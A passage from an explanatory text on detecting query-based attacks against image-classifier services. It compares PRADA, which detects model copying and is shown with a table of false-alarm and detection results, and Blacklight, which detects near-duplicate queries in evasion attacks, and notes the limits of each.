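|---|---|---|---|---|---|
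| MNIST, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without photo sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

Most alarms came soon after the attacker switched from natural or random images to artificial ones. The false-alarm rates are per block of 50 queries, not per customer. At 0.6 per cent per block, a customer who sends 6,000 queries would set off 0.7 false alarms on average. The 0.1 per cent figure excludes the realistic case of a car photographing the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. These sequences set off many false alarms at the threshold needed to catch T-RND.

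PRADA works only if the service can link a client's queries to one account, because it analyses each client separately. It also looks for artificial queries, which many copying methods don't need. *D-ADD* calls PRADA unsuitable for detecting general copying attacks such as Knockoff Nets, which submits natural images.

### Blacklight and near-duplicate queries

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) looks for the near-identical images that direct query attacks submit. It converts each query into a set of hashes, short codes that mostly stay the same when the image changes slightly. It flags a query that shares enough hashes with an earlier one. Because it compares each query with every stored query, it does not need to link queries to accounts. The service has to clear its stored queries periodically, for example every day or two.

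Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected all five attacks they tested, including NES and HopSkipJump. It usually needed two to six queries to detect an attack, but the Boundary Attack took longer, at fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90 per cent of queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, and no attack succeeded when the service rejected the flagged queries. An earlier detector flagged less than 2 per cent of attack queries, and attacks still succeeded against it 78 to 100 per cent of the time.

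Li and colleagues expect Blacklight to raise few false alarms because ordinary users rarely submit near-duplicates. Successive video frames could be an exception, as they were for PRADA. Blacklight is designed to detect evasion rather than copying, and it would miss a copier who submits thousands of different photographs. It might detect extraction attacks that locate boundary points by binary search, since their queries become almost identical. Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can evade PRADA, and later work has found query detectors of this general kind unreliable against attackers who adapt to them.
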